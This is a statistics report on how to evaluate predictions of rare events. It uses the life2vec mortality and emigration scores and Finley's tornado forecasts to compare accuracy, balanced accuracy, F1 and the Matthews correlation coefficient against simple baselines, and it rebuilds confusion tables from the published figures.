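# Scoring predictions of rare events: accuracy, the Matthews correlation coefficient and the area under the lift curve, against majority-class and life-table baselines

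## The prediction task and the study used as the example

Many models in medicine, insurance and social science predict a yes-or-no outcome for a person, such as whether they will die within four years or move abroad. When the event is rare, these models are hard to evaluate, because a rule that predicts "no" for everyone is right almost every time. A model that finds most of the people who will die may still raise more false alarms than true ones, because there are so many more survivors. Statisticians use several measures to deal with this, and the same model can score well on one measure and poorly on another. A score therefore means little without a baseline, which is the result of a much simpler rule on the same people.

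### From a record to a yes or no

A prediction model takes what is on record about a person and returns a number, the score, which is higher for people who seem more likely to have the event. Logistic regression, one of the oldest methods, gets there by a weighted sum. Suppose a model uses only age and sex, with these invented weights:

z = −7.7 + 0.08 × age + 0.5 (for men only)

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

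The second formula converts the sum to a number between 0 and 1, so that the score can serve as a probability. For a man of 60, z is −2.4 and the score is 0.083, a risk of about 8%. For a woman of 40, z is −4.5 and the score is 0.011. Larger models have thousands or millions of weights rather than three, but they produce the same kind of score.

To turn the score into a prediction, we choose a cut-off and count everyone above it as a "yes". The conventional cut-off of 0.5 can work very badly when the event is rare. Among people aged 35 to 65, this small model's highest possible score is 0.12, for a man of 65, so with a cut-off of 0.5 it would never predict a death.

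One remedy is to lower the cut-off. Another is to train the model on data with about as many deaths as survivals, which raises all the scores. If 4% of people die, survivors outnumber deaths by 24 to 1, so training on equal numbers multiplies everyone's odds (the score divided by one minus the score) by 24. The man's score rises from 0.083 to 0.69 and the woman's from 0.011 to 0.21. The ranking stays the same, but the scores are no longer probabilities of death. A score of 0.5 now corresponds to a real risk of 4%, the population average.

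### The confusion table

In an invented example, 40 of 1,000 people die within four years. The 40 are called positives, which in this field means only that the event happened to them, and the other 960 are negatives. A model flags 120 of the 1,000 as likely to die because their scores reach its cut-off. The confusion table counts the correct and incorrect predictions for the positives and the negatives.

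| | Died (positive) | Survived (negative) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to die | 24 true positives | 96 false positives | 120 |
| Predicted to survive | 16 false negatives | 864 true negatives | 880 |
| Total | 40 | 960 | 1,000 |

Five quantities follow from it:

- Prevalence (π) is the share of positives among everyone tested: 40 / 1,000 = 4%. It describes the people and has nothing to do with the model.
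- The true positive rate, or recall, is the share of positives that the model flags: 24 / 40 = 60%.
- The false positive rate is the share of negatives that the model flags: 96 / 960 = 10%.
- Precision is the share of flagged people who are positives: 24 / 120 = 20%.
- The flagged share (θ) is the share of all tested people whom the model flags: 120 / 1,000 = 12%.

The flagged share, θ, is π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate, which here is 0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.1 = 0.12. Precision is π × recall / θ, which here is 0.024 / 0.12 = 0.2.

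Because prevalence appears in the formula for precision, the same model can have very different precision on different groups of people. If the recall stays at 60% and the false positive rate at 10%, but the test set contains 500 people who died and 500 who survived, the model flags 300 of the first group and 50 of the second. Its precision rises from 20% to 86% (300 / 350). Any score that uses precision therefore depends on the prevalence in the test set, which readers need to know before comparing two published figures.

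A confusion table also describes only one cut-off. If a higher cut-off makes the model flag only 30 people, 12 of whom die, recall drops to 30% and precision doubles to 40%. If the cut-off is above everyone's score, the model flags nobody, so recall is zero and precision is undefined, because it is zero divided by zero. This is the majority-class baseline for a rare event, which predicts that nobody will die.

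### The life2vec study

This report uses life2vec as its example. Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues (2023) trained the model on Danish national registers and described it in *Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*. They posted a preprint in June 2023, and *Nature Computational Science* published the article that December. Brixen (2023) announced the article for the Technical University of Denmark in *Artificial intelligence can predict events in people's lives*. Life2vec is a suitable example because the team scored its predictions of mortality and emigration in several ways and printed the results of very simple baselines next to their own.

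The data come from labour and health registers and run from 1 January 2008 to 31 December 2015. The labour records cover each taxable income a resident receives, such as a salary, pension or student grant, with details like job type, industry and municipality. The health records cover hospital contacts, with the diagnosis and urgency of each.

The registers cover all of Denmark's roughly six million residents, but the study used 3,252,086 of them. Savcisens and colleagues kept people who were alive and living in Denmark on 31 December 2015, were between 25 and 65, had consistent records of sex and birthday, and had at least 12 entries in the labour data for 2015. The requirement of 12 entries, roughly one income a month, excludes people with little or no registered income that year, so the study's scores do not show how well the predictions work for them.

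For the mortality task, the team narrowed the age range further, since very few young adults die and the risk at older ages is high anyway. This left 2,301,993 people aged 35 to 65. The count comes from the preprint, which gives the range as 35 to 55. The wider range comes from the FAQ that the team's research group, the Social Complexity Lab (2023), released after publication, and the age bands in the published supplement to *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* also run from 35 to 64. The wider range also fits the count better, because 2,301,993 is 71% of the 3,252,086 people aged 25 to 65 (2,301,993 / 3,252,086 = 0.708), which is plausible for a range covering 30 of those 40 years of age but hardly plausible for one covering 20.

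The task was to predict whether each person would die within four years of 1 January 2016. According to the FAQ, more than 95% of this group survived, so the prevalence of death was below 5%.

Before narrowing the sample by age, the team randomly split the 3,252,086 people 70:15:15 into a training set of 2,276,460 and validation and test sets of 487,812 each. They used the validation set to check during training whether the model was still improving, and stopped when it was not. They used the test set to measure the finished model on people who were not in the training set. The mortality task kept the same split but dropped people outside its age range. If the proportions held, about 345,000 people remained for testing (0.15 × 2,301,993).

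The data were split by person, not by date, so people in the test set lived through the same years as those in the training set, under the same health service and economy. The scores therefore measure how well a model generalizes to other Danes of the same period, not how well it would predict in a later one. According to the supplement, the authors cannot guarantee the model's performance beyond 2020.

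In training, the team resampled the data so that deaths and survivals were about equally common, then set the cut-off at 0.5. As in the age-and-sex example above, life2vec's scores are therefore not chances of dying. In the supplement, one person who survived the four years has a "probability" of early death of 0.23. Because the model was trained on balanced data, that score points to a below-average risk, even though fewer than 5% of the population die.

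The team's other choice was to score the models on a subsample of 100,000 people rather than the whole test set. The supplement calls this subsample "semi-random" but does not explain the term. This calls for some caution, because a subsample with a larger share of deaths than the full test set would raise precision, and every score that depends on it, without any change in the model.

Emigration was a second task, which Scientific American described as forecasting whether someone would make an international move. The supplement gives its results but neither the ages of the people nor the length of the period, so the emigration scores are harder to interpret than the mortality ones. (A third task, predicting answers to personality questions, had five ordered answers and no rare event.)

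Other researchers have since worked on this kind of prediction. *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) used language models to predict house moves in Sweden. *LifeSentence* (2026) credits life2vec with showing that sequences of events contain information about mortality, but notes as a drawback that training such a model from scratch takes a very large dataset. *Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register data* (2026) reports the less encouraging result stated in its title.

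### The predictors and their published scores

Life2vec had six competitors on mortality. From the most elaborate to the simplest, they were:

- a recurrent neural network, which took the same dated sequence of events as life2vec;
- a feed-forward neural network, which took only counts of how often each kind of entry appeared in a person's record over a year;
- a logistic regression on the same counts;
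- "life tables", which despite the name was a logistic regression on age and sex alone;
- a random guess;
- the majority-class baseline, which gives everyone the commoner outcome.

All the trained models used data on the same people, in the same batches. The team also tuned the two networks and the logistic regression on counts, which makes the comparison fairer than one against untuned models. For emigration, the supplement has results only for life2vec, the recurrent network, the random guess and the majority class.

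The table below gives the scores from the supplement, with the columns in a different order and 95% confidence intervals in brackets. Higher is better in every column except the last, which is the number of weights that training adjusts.

| Task and predictor | "Accuracy" | C-MCC | AUL | F1 | Model size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mortality** | | | | | |
| life2vec | 0.788 [0.782, 0.794] | 0.413 [0.410, 0.422] | 0.845 | 0.443 [0.435, 0.451] | 8.4 million |
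| Recurrent network | 0.778 [0.771, 0.783] | 0.369 [0.361, 0.378] | 0.834 | 0.395 [0.389, 0.402] | 1.5 million |
| Feed-forward network | 0.768 [0.762, 0.774] | 0.340 [0.332, 0.348] | 0.822 | 0.345 [0.339, 0.350] | 8.4 million |
| Logistic regression | 0.639 [0.633, 0.645] | 0.149 [0.142, 0.155] | 0.735 | 0.201 [0.198, 0.204] | 2,000 |
| Life tables | 0.555 [0.548, 0.562] | 0.059 [0.051, 0.066] | 0.650 | 0.161 [0.158, 0.164] | 3 |
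| Random | 0.496 [0.489, 0.503] | −0.005 [−0.011, 0.002] | 0.497 | 0.132 [0.128, 0.135] | – |
| Majority class | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.497 | – | – |
| **Emigration** | | | | | |
| life2vec | 0.731 [0.719, 0.744] | 0.168 [0.159, 0.177] | 0.802 | 0.130 [0.125, 0.134] | 8.4 million |
| Recurrent network | 0.714 [0.702, 0.726] | 0.144 [0.136, 0.151] | 0.786 | 0.106 [0.103, 0.110] | 1.5 million |
| Random | 0.499 [0.486, 0.513] | 0.000 [−0.001, 0.009] | 0.504 | 0.052 [0.049, 0.055] | – |
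| Majority class | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.504 | – | – |

C-MCC, the study's main score, is the Matthews correlation coefficient between predicted and true outcomes, corrected for people whose outcome is unknown because they left the country or dropped out of the records. AUL is the area under the lift curve. It depends only on how the model ranks people, so it needs no cut-off, and the researchers also used it to decide when to stop training. The "accuracy" column gives balanced accuracy, the average of the share of positives classified correctly and the share of negatives classified correctly. Its top entry is the 78.8% that the press reported worldwide. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. The intervals come from resampling the people in the test set 5,000 times.

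On mortality, the five trained models rank in the same order on all four scores, but the gaps between them differ in size. Calculated from the table, life2vec's lead over the recurrent network is 12% in C-MCC (0.413 / 0.369 = 1.12) and about the same in F1, but only 1.3% in AUL (0.845 / 0.834 = 1.013) and in balanced accuracy. Part of the difference arises because the scales start at different points, with a random guess scoring about 0.5 on AUL and balanced accuracy and about 0 on C-MCC. Savcisens and colleagues use the C-MCC comparison as their headline result and put the lead at 11%.

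The two tasks differ even more. Life2vec's C-MCC falls by more than half from mortality to emigration, from 0.413 to 0.168, and its F1 falls from 0.443 to 0.130. Its AUL falls only from 0.845 to 0.802, which makes emigration look just slightly harder to predict.

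## Why accuracy misleads when the event is rare

Accuracy is the share of all predictions that are right. In the invented example of 1,000 people, the model is right about 24 of the 40 deaths and 864 of the 960 survivors, so its accuracy is 888 / 1,000, or 88.8%. The majority-class baseline predicts that everyone survives, so it is right about all 960 survivors and its accuracy is 96%. It scores higher than the model even though it misses every death and the model identifies 60% of them.

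### How prevalence enters

Accuracy is an average of the model's success on the positives and its success on the negatives, weighted by how many there are of each:

accuracy = π × recall + (1 − π) × (1 − false positive rate)

In the example, accuracy is 0.04 × 0.6 + 0.96 × 0.9 = 0.888. Because only 4% of the people die, predicting every death instead of none raises accuracy by just 4 percentage points, while false alarms can lower it by up to 96.

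The majority-class baseline flags nobody. Its recall and false positive rate are both zero, so its accuracy is 1 − π, where π is the prevalence. This accuracy rises as the event gets rarer, from 96% at a prevalence of 4% to 99.9% at one in 1,000.

A model beats the baseline on accuracy only if it has more true positives than false positives, which is the same as a precision above 50%. The baseline predicts that everyone survives, so flagging a person who dies turns a wrong prediction into a right one, and flagging a person who survives turns a right prediction into a wrong one. The example model gains 24 right predictions and loses 96, so its total falls from 960 to 888. A precision above 50% is hard to achieve when the event is rare. If nobody's risk of dying is above 50%, even a model that gave each person's exact risk could not be expected to beat the baseline, because no flag would be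 more likely right than wrong.

A method can also have high accuracy but poor recall. Emmert-Streib, Moutari and Dehmer (2019), in *A comprehensive survey of error measures for evaluating binary decision making*, simulated a test with a prevalence of 10% and recall fixed at 50%. As false alarms fell to zero, accuracy rose to 95%, although the method still missed half of the positives.

### Finley's tornado forecasts

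The classic case comes from weather forecasting. In the spring of 1884 John Finley, a sergeant in the US Army Signal Corps, issued forecasts for 18 districts of the central and eastern United States, usually twice a day, of whether conditions favoured tornadoes. Murphy (1996), in *The Finley Affair*, pooled the results for March to May:

| | Tornado | No tornado | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tornado forecast | 28 | 72 | 100 |
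| No tornado forecast | 23 | 2,680 | 2,703 |
| Total | 51 | 2,752 | 2,803 |

The counts agree with Finley's monthly figures, which Murphy reprints. For example, the monthly tornado forecasts (43, 25, 10 and 22) add up to 100, and the correct ones (6, 11, 8 and 3) add up to 28.

Finley's tornado forecasts were right 2,708 times out of 2,803, or 96.6%. Two months after the results came out, G. K. Gilbert replied in the same journal that a forecaster who never predicted a tornado would have been right 2,752 times, or 98.2%. That forecaster would have missed Finley's 28 hits but avoided his 72 false alarms.

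Finley's eight-hour forecasts in May did beat Gilbert's rule. Of his 10 tornado forecasts, 8 came true, and his accuracy was 550 / 558, or 98.6%. Never forecasting a tornado would have scored 544 / 558, or 97.5%. This was the only one of the four sets of forecasts in which more than half of the tornado warnings were right, so it is the only one where the precision rule predicts higher accuracy than never forecasting a tornado. Accuracy by district is even less informative. Some districts had 100% for all three months, according to CAWCR's *Finley (1884) Tornado Forecasts*, a page from an Australian weather research body, but anyone can get 100% in a district without tornadoes by never forecasting one.

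Finley's forecasts were still far better than nothing. They caught 28 of the 51 tornadoes (55%) with a false positive rate of 2.6% (72 / 2,752). Tornadoes followed 28% of the tornado forecasts, compared with 1.8% of all forecasts. The 28% may be an underestimate, because Finley considered the tornado reports incomplete and some of the false alarms may have been unreported tornadoes.

Within months, three critics had proposed better scores than accuracy, which was 0.966 for these forecasts. Murphy works out each score for this table. Gilbert left out the 2,680 easy cases and divided the hits by all occasions on which a tornado was either forecast or seen, which gives 28 / 123 = 0.228. Subtracting the roughly two hits that Finley could have expected by luck lowers this to 0.216. The philosopher C. S. Peirce subtracted the false positive rate from the recall, which gives 0.523. The mathematician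 M. H. Doolittle's score is 0.142, the square of what is now called the Matthews correlation coefficient.

Peirce's score is zero for any rule that makes the same forecast every time. Balanced accuracy rescales Peirce's score by adding one and dividing by two. Finley's balanced accuracy is therefore 0.76, compared with 0.5 for never forecasting a tornado.

### What the 78% measured

Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?* reported that life2vec was "more than 78 percent accurate at predicting mortality" and about 73% accurate at predicting moves out of Denmark. A reader might take the first figure to mean that 78% of all the predictions were right, that the model caught 78% of the deaths, or that 78% of the people it flagged died. All three readings are wrong, because both figures are balanced accuracies:

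balanced accuracy = (recall + 1 − false positive rate) / 2

The methods section of *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* lists a "corrected balanced accuracy score" among the study's measures. In the supplement, the column heading is "C-Accuracy" for mortality but just "Accuracy" for emigration, so it is easy to mistake the emigration scores for plain accuracy. Both columns must be balanced accuracy, since the majority-class baseline scores 0.5 in each. That is the average of its accuracy on the positives, which is 0, and on the negatives, which is 1. Its plain accuracy would be well above 0.9.

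In its FAQ, the Social Complexity Lab (2023) explains the 78.8% as the accuracy on a balanced dataset, "equivalent of" 50,000 people who survived and 50,000 who died. This is the same as balanced accuracy, since the two formulas are identical when π = 0.5. But the test set contained at most about 17,000 deaths, if fewer than 5% of its roughly 345,000 people died. The published F1 scores also show that the test data were far from balanced. On balanced data, a coin toss would have an F1 of 0.5, while the random guess in the supplement has an F1 of 0.132.

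Scientific American pointed out that guessing that everyone survives is already quite accurate. It also quoted the sociologist Matthew Salganik, who found it hard to tell how well life2vec does relative to reality. A confusion table would help. The supplement does not include one, but readers can calculate one from the scores it reports.

### Rebuilding the mortality table

The table is calculated from three published numbers: the random guess's F1 of 0.132, and life2vec's balanced accuracy of 0.788 and C-MCC of 0.413. Life2vec's published F1 of 0.443 is used to check the result. Intermediate values are rounded below but not in the calculation.

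1. **Prevalence.** A random guess that flags half the people has a recall of 0.5 and a precision equal to π, so its F1 is π / (π + 0.5). Setting this to 0.132 gives π = 0.5 × 0.132 / 0.868 = 0.076.
2. **The gap between recall and false positive rate.** From the formula for balanced accuracy, the gap is 2 × 0.788 − 1 = 0.576.
3. **Flagged share.** The Matthews correlation coefficient equals this gap times √(π(1 − π) / (θ(1 − θ))). With a coefficient of 0.413, θ(1 − θ) = 0.0703 × (0.576 / 0.413)² = 0.137, so θ = 0.163. (The equation has a second solution, θ = 0.837, but it would need a recall above 1.)
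4. **False positive rate and recall.** Since θ = false positive rate + π × gap, the false positive rate is 0.163 − 0.076 × 0.576 = 0.120. Adding the gap gives a recall of 0.696.
5. **Precision.** This is π × recall / θ = 0.076 × 0.696 / 0.163 = 0.324.
6. **Check.** The implied F1 is 2 × 0.324 × 0.696 / (0.324 + 0.696) = 0.442. The supplement has 0.443.

For 100,000 people, rounded to the nearest ten, this gives:

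| Mortality, rebuilt | Died | Survived | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to die | 5,290 | 11,050 | 16,340 |
| Predicted to survive | 2,310 | 81,350 | 83,660 |
| Total | 7,600 | 92,400 | 100,000 |

By this reconstruction, life2vec correctly predicted about 70% of the deaths, and about 32% of the people it flagged died. Its accuracy was (5,290 + 81,350) / 100,000 = 86.6%, compared with 92.4% for the majority-class baseline. The press figure was therefore lower than the model's accuracy, higher than the share of deaths it predicted, and more than twice the share of flagged people who died.

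The model is still useful. A person it flagged was more than four times as likely to die as the average person in the test (0.324 / 0.076 = 4.3), and the sixth of people it flagged included most of those who died.

The most important assumption in the reconstruction is that the random guess flags half the people, since the paper does not explain how the guess was drawn for this task. For the personality questions, the paper used two kinds of random guess, one of which followed the real distribution of answers. A guess of that kind for mortality would flag people at the same rate as they die, and its F1 would equal the prevalence, which would then be 13.2%. Repeating the steps with that prevalence gives life2vec an F1 of 0.472, which is outside the published interval of 0.435 to 0.451 and a much worse fit than assuming that the guess flags half the people.

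The steps also assume that the corrected scores all come from one ordinary confusion table, but the correction for people with unknown outcomes may not preserve the usual relations between scores exactly. For the recurrent network, the check gives 0.394 against a published 0.395, about as close as for life2vec. For the feed-forward network, it gives 0.364 against a published 0.345. The counts are therefore best read as approximate.

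A prevalence of 7.6% conflicts with the Social Complexity Lab's statement that more than 95% of the group survived. The "semi-random" subsample of 100,000 may have contained a higher share of deaths than the population, or the correction may count some people with unknown outcomes as deaths. The uncertainty makes little difference to the comparison with the baseline. With a prevalence of 5% and the same balanced accuracy and C-MCC, the recall would be 0.65, the precision 0.32 and the plain accuracy 91%, against 95% for the majority-class baseline. The implied F1 would be 0.425, however, so 7.6% agrees better with the published scores.

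### Rebuilding the emigration table

The same steps work for emigration. The random guess's F1 of 0.052 implies a prevalence of 0.5 × 0.052 / 0.948 = 0.027. Life2vec's balanced accuracy of 0.731 gives a gap of 0.462 between recall and the false positive rate. Its C-MCC is 0.168, so the flagged share θ satisfies θ(1 − θ) = 0.0267 × (0.462 / 0.168)² = 0.202, which gives θ = 0.280. The false positive rate is then 0.280 − 0.027 × 0.462 = 0.268, the recall 0.730 and the precision 0.071. The implied F1 is 0.130, which matches the published value.

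| Emigration, rebuilt | Emigrated | Stayed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted to emigrate | 2,000 | 26,030 | 28,030 |
| Predicted to stay | 740 | 71,230 | 71,970 |
| Total | 2,740 | 97,260 | 100,000 |

These figures also show that the random guess did not follow the real share of emigrants. If it had, the prevalence would be 5.2% and θ(1 − θ) would have to be 0.37, but that product is at most 0.25 for any flagged share θ.

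Life2vec flagged more than a quarter of the people as emigrants, and 93% of those it flagged stayed. Its accuracy was 73.2%, against 97.3% for predicting that nobody leaves. The press figure of 73% is right on two of the three readings, as the share of correct predictions and as the share of emigrants identified. The two shares are close because the model classified emigrants (73.0%) and people who stayed (73.2%) about equally well, and accuracy is a weighted average of those two rates. The figure is still misleading without a baseline, because a reader would naturally compare it with a coin toss rather than with the 97.3%.

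### What balanced accuracy and F1 leave out

Balanced accuracy depends only on the recall and the false positive rate, so it stays the same however rare the event is. This makes it useful for comparing tests on groups with different prevalence, but it doesn't measure precision. The table below shows what the other scores would be at different prevalences, using the recall (0.696) and false positive rate (0.120) reconstructed for mortality.

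| Prevalence | Balanced accuracy | Precision | F1 | Plain accuracy | Majority-class accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.788 | 85% | 0.77 | 78.8% | 50% |
| 7.6% | 0.788 | 32% | 0.44 | 86.6% | 92.4% |
| 1% | 0.788 | 5.6% | 0.10 | 87.9% | 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.788 | 0.6% | 0.01 | 88.0% | 99.9% |

Flags are usually right in the first row and wrong more than 99% of the time in the last, although balanced accuracy is the same in both.

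Medical screening has the same problem. In *Bayesian analysis of the prevalence bias*, Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) trained a small neural network to classify lung nodules as malignant or benign, using 357 malignant and 322 benign cases. It was right about 75% of the time, with similar error rates for both kinds. If only one nodule in 100 were malignant, as might happen in screening, the network would misclassify one benign nodule in four. About one person in four would be called back for further tests, and only about 3% of them would have a malignant nodule (precision = 0.0075 / 0.255). Always predicting "benign" would be right 99% of the time. Le Folgoc and colleagues conclude that good results in the laboratory can be misleading about performance in use, and that accuracy alone is a poor measure.

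F1 does include precision. As a harmonic mean, it is closer to the smaller of precision and recall than an ordinary average would be. In terms of the confusion table,

F1 = 2 × true positives / (2 × true positives + false positives + false negatives)

The F1 formula does not include true negatives, so a model gets no credit for the thousands of easy cases. The supplement leaves the majority-class baseline's F1 blank, presumably because its precision is undefined.

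F1 has no fixed value for an uninformative guess, though. Flagging everyone gives a recall of 1 and a precision equal to the prevalence π, so F1 is 2π / (1 + π). With the rebuilt prevalences, this is 0.141 for mortality and 0.053 for emigration, slightly more than the random guess gets on either task. These are the baselines for Life2vec's F1 scores of 0.443 on mortality and 0.130 on emigration.

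Life2vec's F1 score falls from 0.443 for deaths to 0.130 for emigration partly because emigration is rarer. With the same recall and false positive rate as for deaths, its F1 at emigration's prevalence of 2.7% would have been only 0.23. The rest of the fall reflects weaker predictions, as the model wrongly predicted emigration for 27% of the people who stayed in Denmark but death for only 12% of those who survived.

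F1 also gives precision and recall equal weight, which may not suit the purpose. Emmert-Streib and colleagues describe a general version with an adjustable weight, β, which favors recall more as it increases. They conclude that no single measure is enough and recommend reporting several together.

### When accuracy is the right score

Accuracy gives every mistake the same weight. It is the right score when a false alarm and a missed case do equal harm and the event is as common in the test group as among the people on whom the model will be used. Both conditions might hold for a statistics office that fills in missing yes-or-no entries in a register, if either kind of mistake spoils one record. The office should then use the majority-class baseline if it is more accurate than the model.

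Missed cases and false alarms rarely do equal harm when the event is a death, a tornado or a tumour. Suppose a missed case is k times as bad as a false alarm. Compared with never predicting the event, a model avoids k units of harm for each true positive and causes one for each false positive, so it is worth using if k is greater than false positives / true positives. The break-even value of k is 72 / 28 = 2.6 for Finley's forecasts. From the rebuilt tables, it is 11,050 / 5,290 = 2.1 for life2vec on mortality and 26,030 / 2,000 = 13 on emigration.

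Flagging everyone is better than using the model when k is greater than true negatives / false negatives, which for mortality is 81,350 / 2,310 = 35. At its published cut-off, life2vec therefore does better than flagging everyone or flagging no one if a missed death is between about 2 and 35 times as bad as a false alarm. Outside that range, users would need a different cut-off or no model at all.

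Balanced accuracy has a built-in value of k. It gives the positives and the negatives equal weight as groups, so each missed positive counts as much as (1 − π) / π false alarms, or about 12 for mortality and 35 for emigration. These weights depend only on how rare the event was among the people tested, so they would change in a test group where the event was more or less common, even if the harm done by each mistake stayed the same.

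## The Matthews correlation coefficient and the choice of cut-off

The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is the correlation between two yes-or-no variables: whether the model flagged a person, and whether the event happened to them. It is 1 when every prediction is right, −1 when every prediction is wrong, and 0 when flagged people are just as likely as everyone else to have the event. Predicting "no" for everyone scores 0, so MCC avoids the main fault of accuracy. MCC also drops when most flags are false alarms, whereas balanced accuracy can stay high. But its value depends on the cut-off and on how common the event is among the people tested.

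### Definition and derivation

With TP, FP, FN and TN for the numbers of true positives, false positives, false negatives and true negatives,

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

The sums under the root are the numbers of people who were flagged, who died, who survived and who were not flagged. In the invented example of 1,000 people, MCC is (24 × 864 − 96 × 16) / √(120 × 40 × 960 × 880) = 19,200 / 63,679 = 0.30.

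The Matthews correlation coefficient is the correlation between two variables, one that is 1 for people who died and 0 for those who survived, and another that is 1 for people who were flagged and 0 for those who were not. A correlation is the covariance of two variables divided by the product of their standard deviations.

1. The averages of the two variables are the prevalence π and the flagged share θ.
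2. The product of the two variables is 1 only for true positives, so its average is π × recall. The covariance is this average minus the product of the two averages, or π × recall − π × θ.
3. Since θ = π × recall + (1 − π) × false positive rate, the covariance simplifies to π(1 − π) × (recall − false positive rate).
4. The standard deviations are √(π(1 − π)) and √(θ(1 − θ)). Dividing by both gives, with TPR for recall and FPR for the false positive rate,

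MCC = √(π(1 − π) / (θ(1 − θ))) × (TPR − FPR)

Ferrer (2022), in *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics*, derives the same form by rearranging the four counts. In the example, the formula gives √(0.0384 / 0.1056) × 0.5 = 0.30. The difference on the right is the score Peirce used for the tornado forecasts, so MCC is Peirce's score multiplied by a factor that depends on how common the event is and how many people the model flags.

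A positive MCC is also the geometric mean of two differences. The first is recall minus the false positive rate, which is 0.5 here. The second is the death rate among flagged people minus the death rate among the rest, which is 0.20 − 0.018 = 0.182. The square root of 0.5 × 0.182 is again 0.30. For rare events, the second difference is usually smaller because precision is low.

Doolittle's 1885 score for Finley's tornado forecasts, 0.142, was the square of the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), so Finley's MCC was √0.142 = 0.38. The statistician Udny Yule described the coefficient in 1912, and statisticians still call it phi. In 1975 the biochemist Brian Matthews used it to compare the predicted and observed structure of a protein, and machine-learning researchers named it after him.

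### Constant predictions

The majority-class baseline flags nobody, so TP and FP are both zero and the formula gives 0 / 0. A prediction that is the same for everyone has no correlation with the outcome. Researchers set MCC to 0 in this case by convention, and the life2vec supplement gives the baseline that value.

The convention is reasonable because a model's MCC shrinks towards 0 as it flags fewer and fewer people at the same precision. A random guess scores 0 on average however many people it flags, because its recall equals its false positive rate. Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, calls this property complete chance correction. It gives MCC a fixed zero point, which F1 lacks. But it also means that a coin toss and the majority-class baseline get the same score, although in the example the coin toss is right half the time and the baseline is right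 96% of the time.

### What happens as the event gets rarer

If a model keeps the same recall and false positive rate but is applied to a population where the event is rarer, a larger share of the cases it flags are false alarms, and MCC falls towards 0. With the recall (0.696) and false positive rate (0.120) reconstructed for life2vec's mortality predictions, MCC is 0.59 at a prevalence of 50%, 0.41 at 7.6%, 0.21 at 1.5% and 0.06 at 0.1%. At low prevalence, the share of cases flagged hardly changes as the event becomes rarer, so MCC is roughly proportional to the square root of the prevalence, and an event that is four times as rare gives about half the MCC.

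The MCC of life2vec falls from 0.413 on mortality to 0.168 on emigration, and a little over half of that fall comes from emigration being rarer. If life2vec kept its mortality recall and false positive rate at emigration's reconstructed prevalence of 2.7%, its MCC would be 0.27. The rest of the fall comes from weaker predictions.

The result is different if the extra negatives are all easy ones. Suppose Finley had also issued forecasts for districts that never have tornadoes, and had correctly predicted none there. His true negatives would grow while the other three counts stayed the same. Dividing the top and bottom of the first formula by TN shows that MCC then approaches

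TP / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)) = √(precision × recall)

In the example of 1,000 people, increasing the true negatives from 864 to 86,400 raises MCC only from 0.302 to about its limit, √(0.2 × 0.6) = 0.346. Finley's MCC of 0.38 was already close to its limit of 0.39. Easy negatives cannot push MCC towards 1 as they do accuracy. But in this limit MCC depends only on precision and recall, as F1 does, except that it takes their geometric mean rather than their harmonic mean.

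### Was the test sample enriched with deaths?

MCC depends on prevalence, so life2vec's headline score of 0.41 depends on how common death was in the test sample. The published scores imply a prevalence of about 7.6%. The actual prevalence among Danes aged 35 to 65 was probably much lower. An annual death rate of just under 4 per 1,000, which is plausible for that age group in a rich country, would mean that about 1.5% die within four years.

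*Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives* states that the split into training, validation and test sets was independent of anything in a person's record, so the split is unlikely to have caused the difference. The remaining possible cause is the "semi-random" subsample of 100,000 people.

The subsample may have been enriched with deaths, but this is unproven and may not fully explain the 7.6% prevalence. If 1.5% of the roughly 345,000 people in the test set died, there were about 5,200 deaths, and a subsample that included all of them would have a prevalence of 5.2%. Reaching 7.6% without counting anyone twice would take 7,600 deaths, which requires a four-year death rate of at least 2.2%. The correction for people with unknown outcomes may account for some of the difference.

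If life2vec kept the same recall and false positive rate on the whole population, its MCC would be about 0.35 at a prevalence of 5% and 0.21 at 1.5%.

### What a cut-off of 0.5 means after balanced training

To convert a score s from balanced training, such as life2vec's, into a real risk, multiply its odds by the real odds of the event:

real risk = πs / (πs + (1 − π)(1 − s))

At life2vec's cut-off of 0.5, this equals the prevalence, so the model flags everyone whose risk is above average. Flagging only people who are more likely to die than to survive would require a cut-off of 1 − π, which is 0.924 at a prevalence of 7.6% and 0.985 at 1.5%. The conversion assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities for the balanced data, an assumption worth checking on data with the real prevalence.

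A cut-off at average risk is the best one for balanced accuracy. Holzmann and Klar (2024), in *Robust performance metrics for imbalanced classification problems*, express cut-offs as the ratio of how common a given set of characteristics is among positives to how common it is among negatives. Balanced accuracy is highest when the model flags everyone for whom this ratio is above 1, which corresponds to a score above 0.5 after balanced training. The best ratio for MCC is higher when the event is rare. Life2vec's main score is thus an MCC measured at the cut-off that is best for balanced accuracy.

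The cut-off also limits the maximum MCC. MCC can be 1 only if the model flags exactly as many people as have the event. If the model flags more, the maximum is √(π(1 − θ) / (θ(1 − π))), which it reaches by flagging every positive. For mortality, where life2vec flagged about 16% of the people, the maximum is 0.65. For emigration, where it flagged 28%, the maximum is only 0.27, so even a model that found every emigrant would have scored lower than life2vec did on mortality.

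By a rough estimate, the best cut-off would have raised life2vec's MCC from the published 0.413 to about 0.44 for mortality, with 8% of people flagged, and from 0.168 to about 0.20 for emigration, with 6% flagged. The supplement has no scores at other cut-offs, so the estimate assumes that the scores of positives and negatives follow two normal curves of equal width, chosen to fit life2vec's rebuilt recall and false positive rate. Holzmann and Klar make the same assumption in their simplest examples.

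The comparison with the recurrent network also depends partly on the cut-off. Rebuilding the network's confusion table from its published scores, in the same way as life2vec's, gives a recall of 71%, slightly above life2vec's 70%, but the network flags 20% of people and life2vec flags 16%. Life2vec's difference between recall and false positive rate is only 4% larger (0.576 against 0.556). The rest of its 12% lead in MCC comes from flagging fewer people. If each model had its best cut-off under the same normal curves, the lead would be about 9%, so most of it does not depend on the choice of 0.5.

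### Choosing the cut-off on validation data

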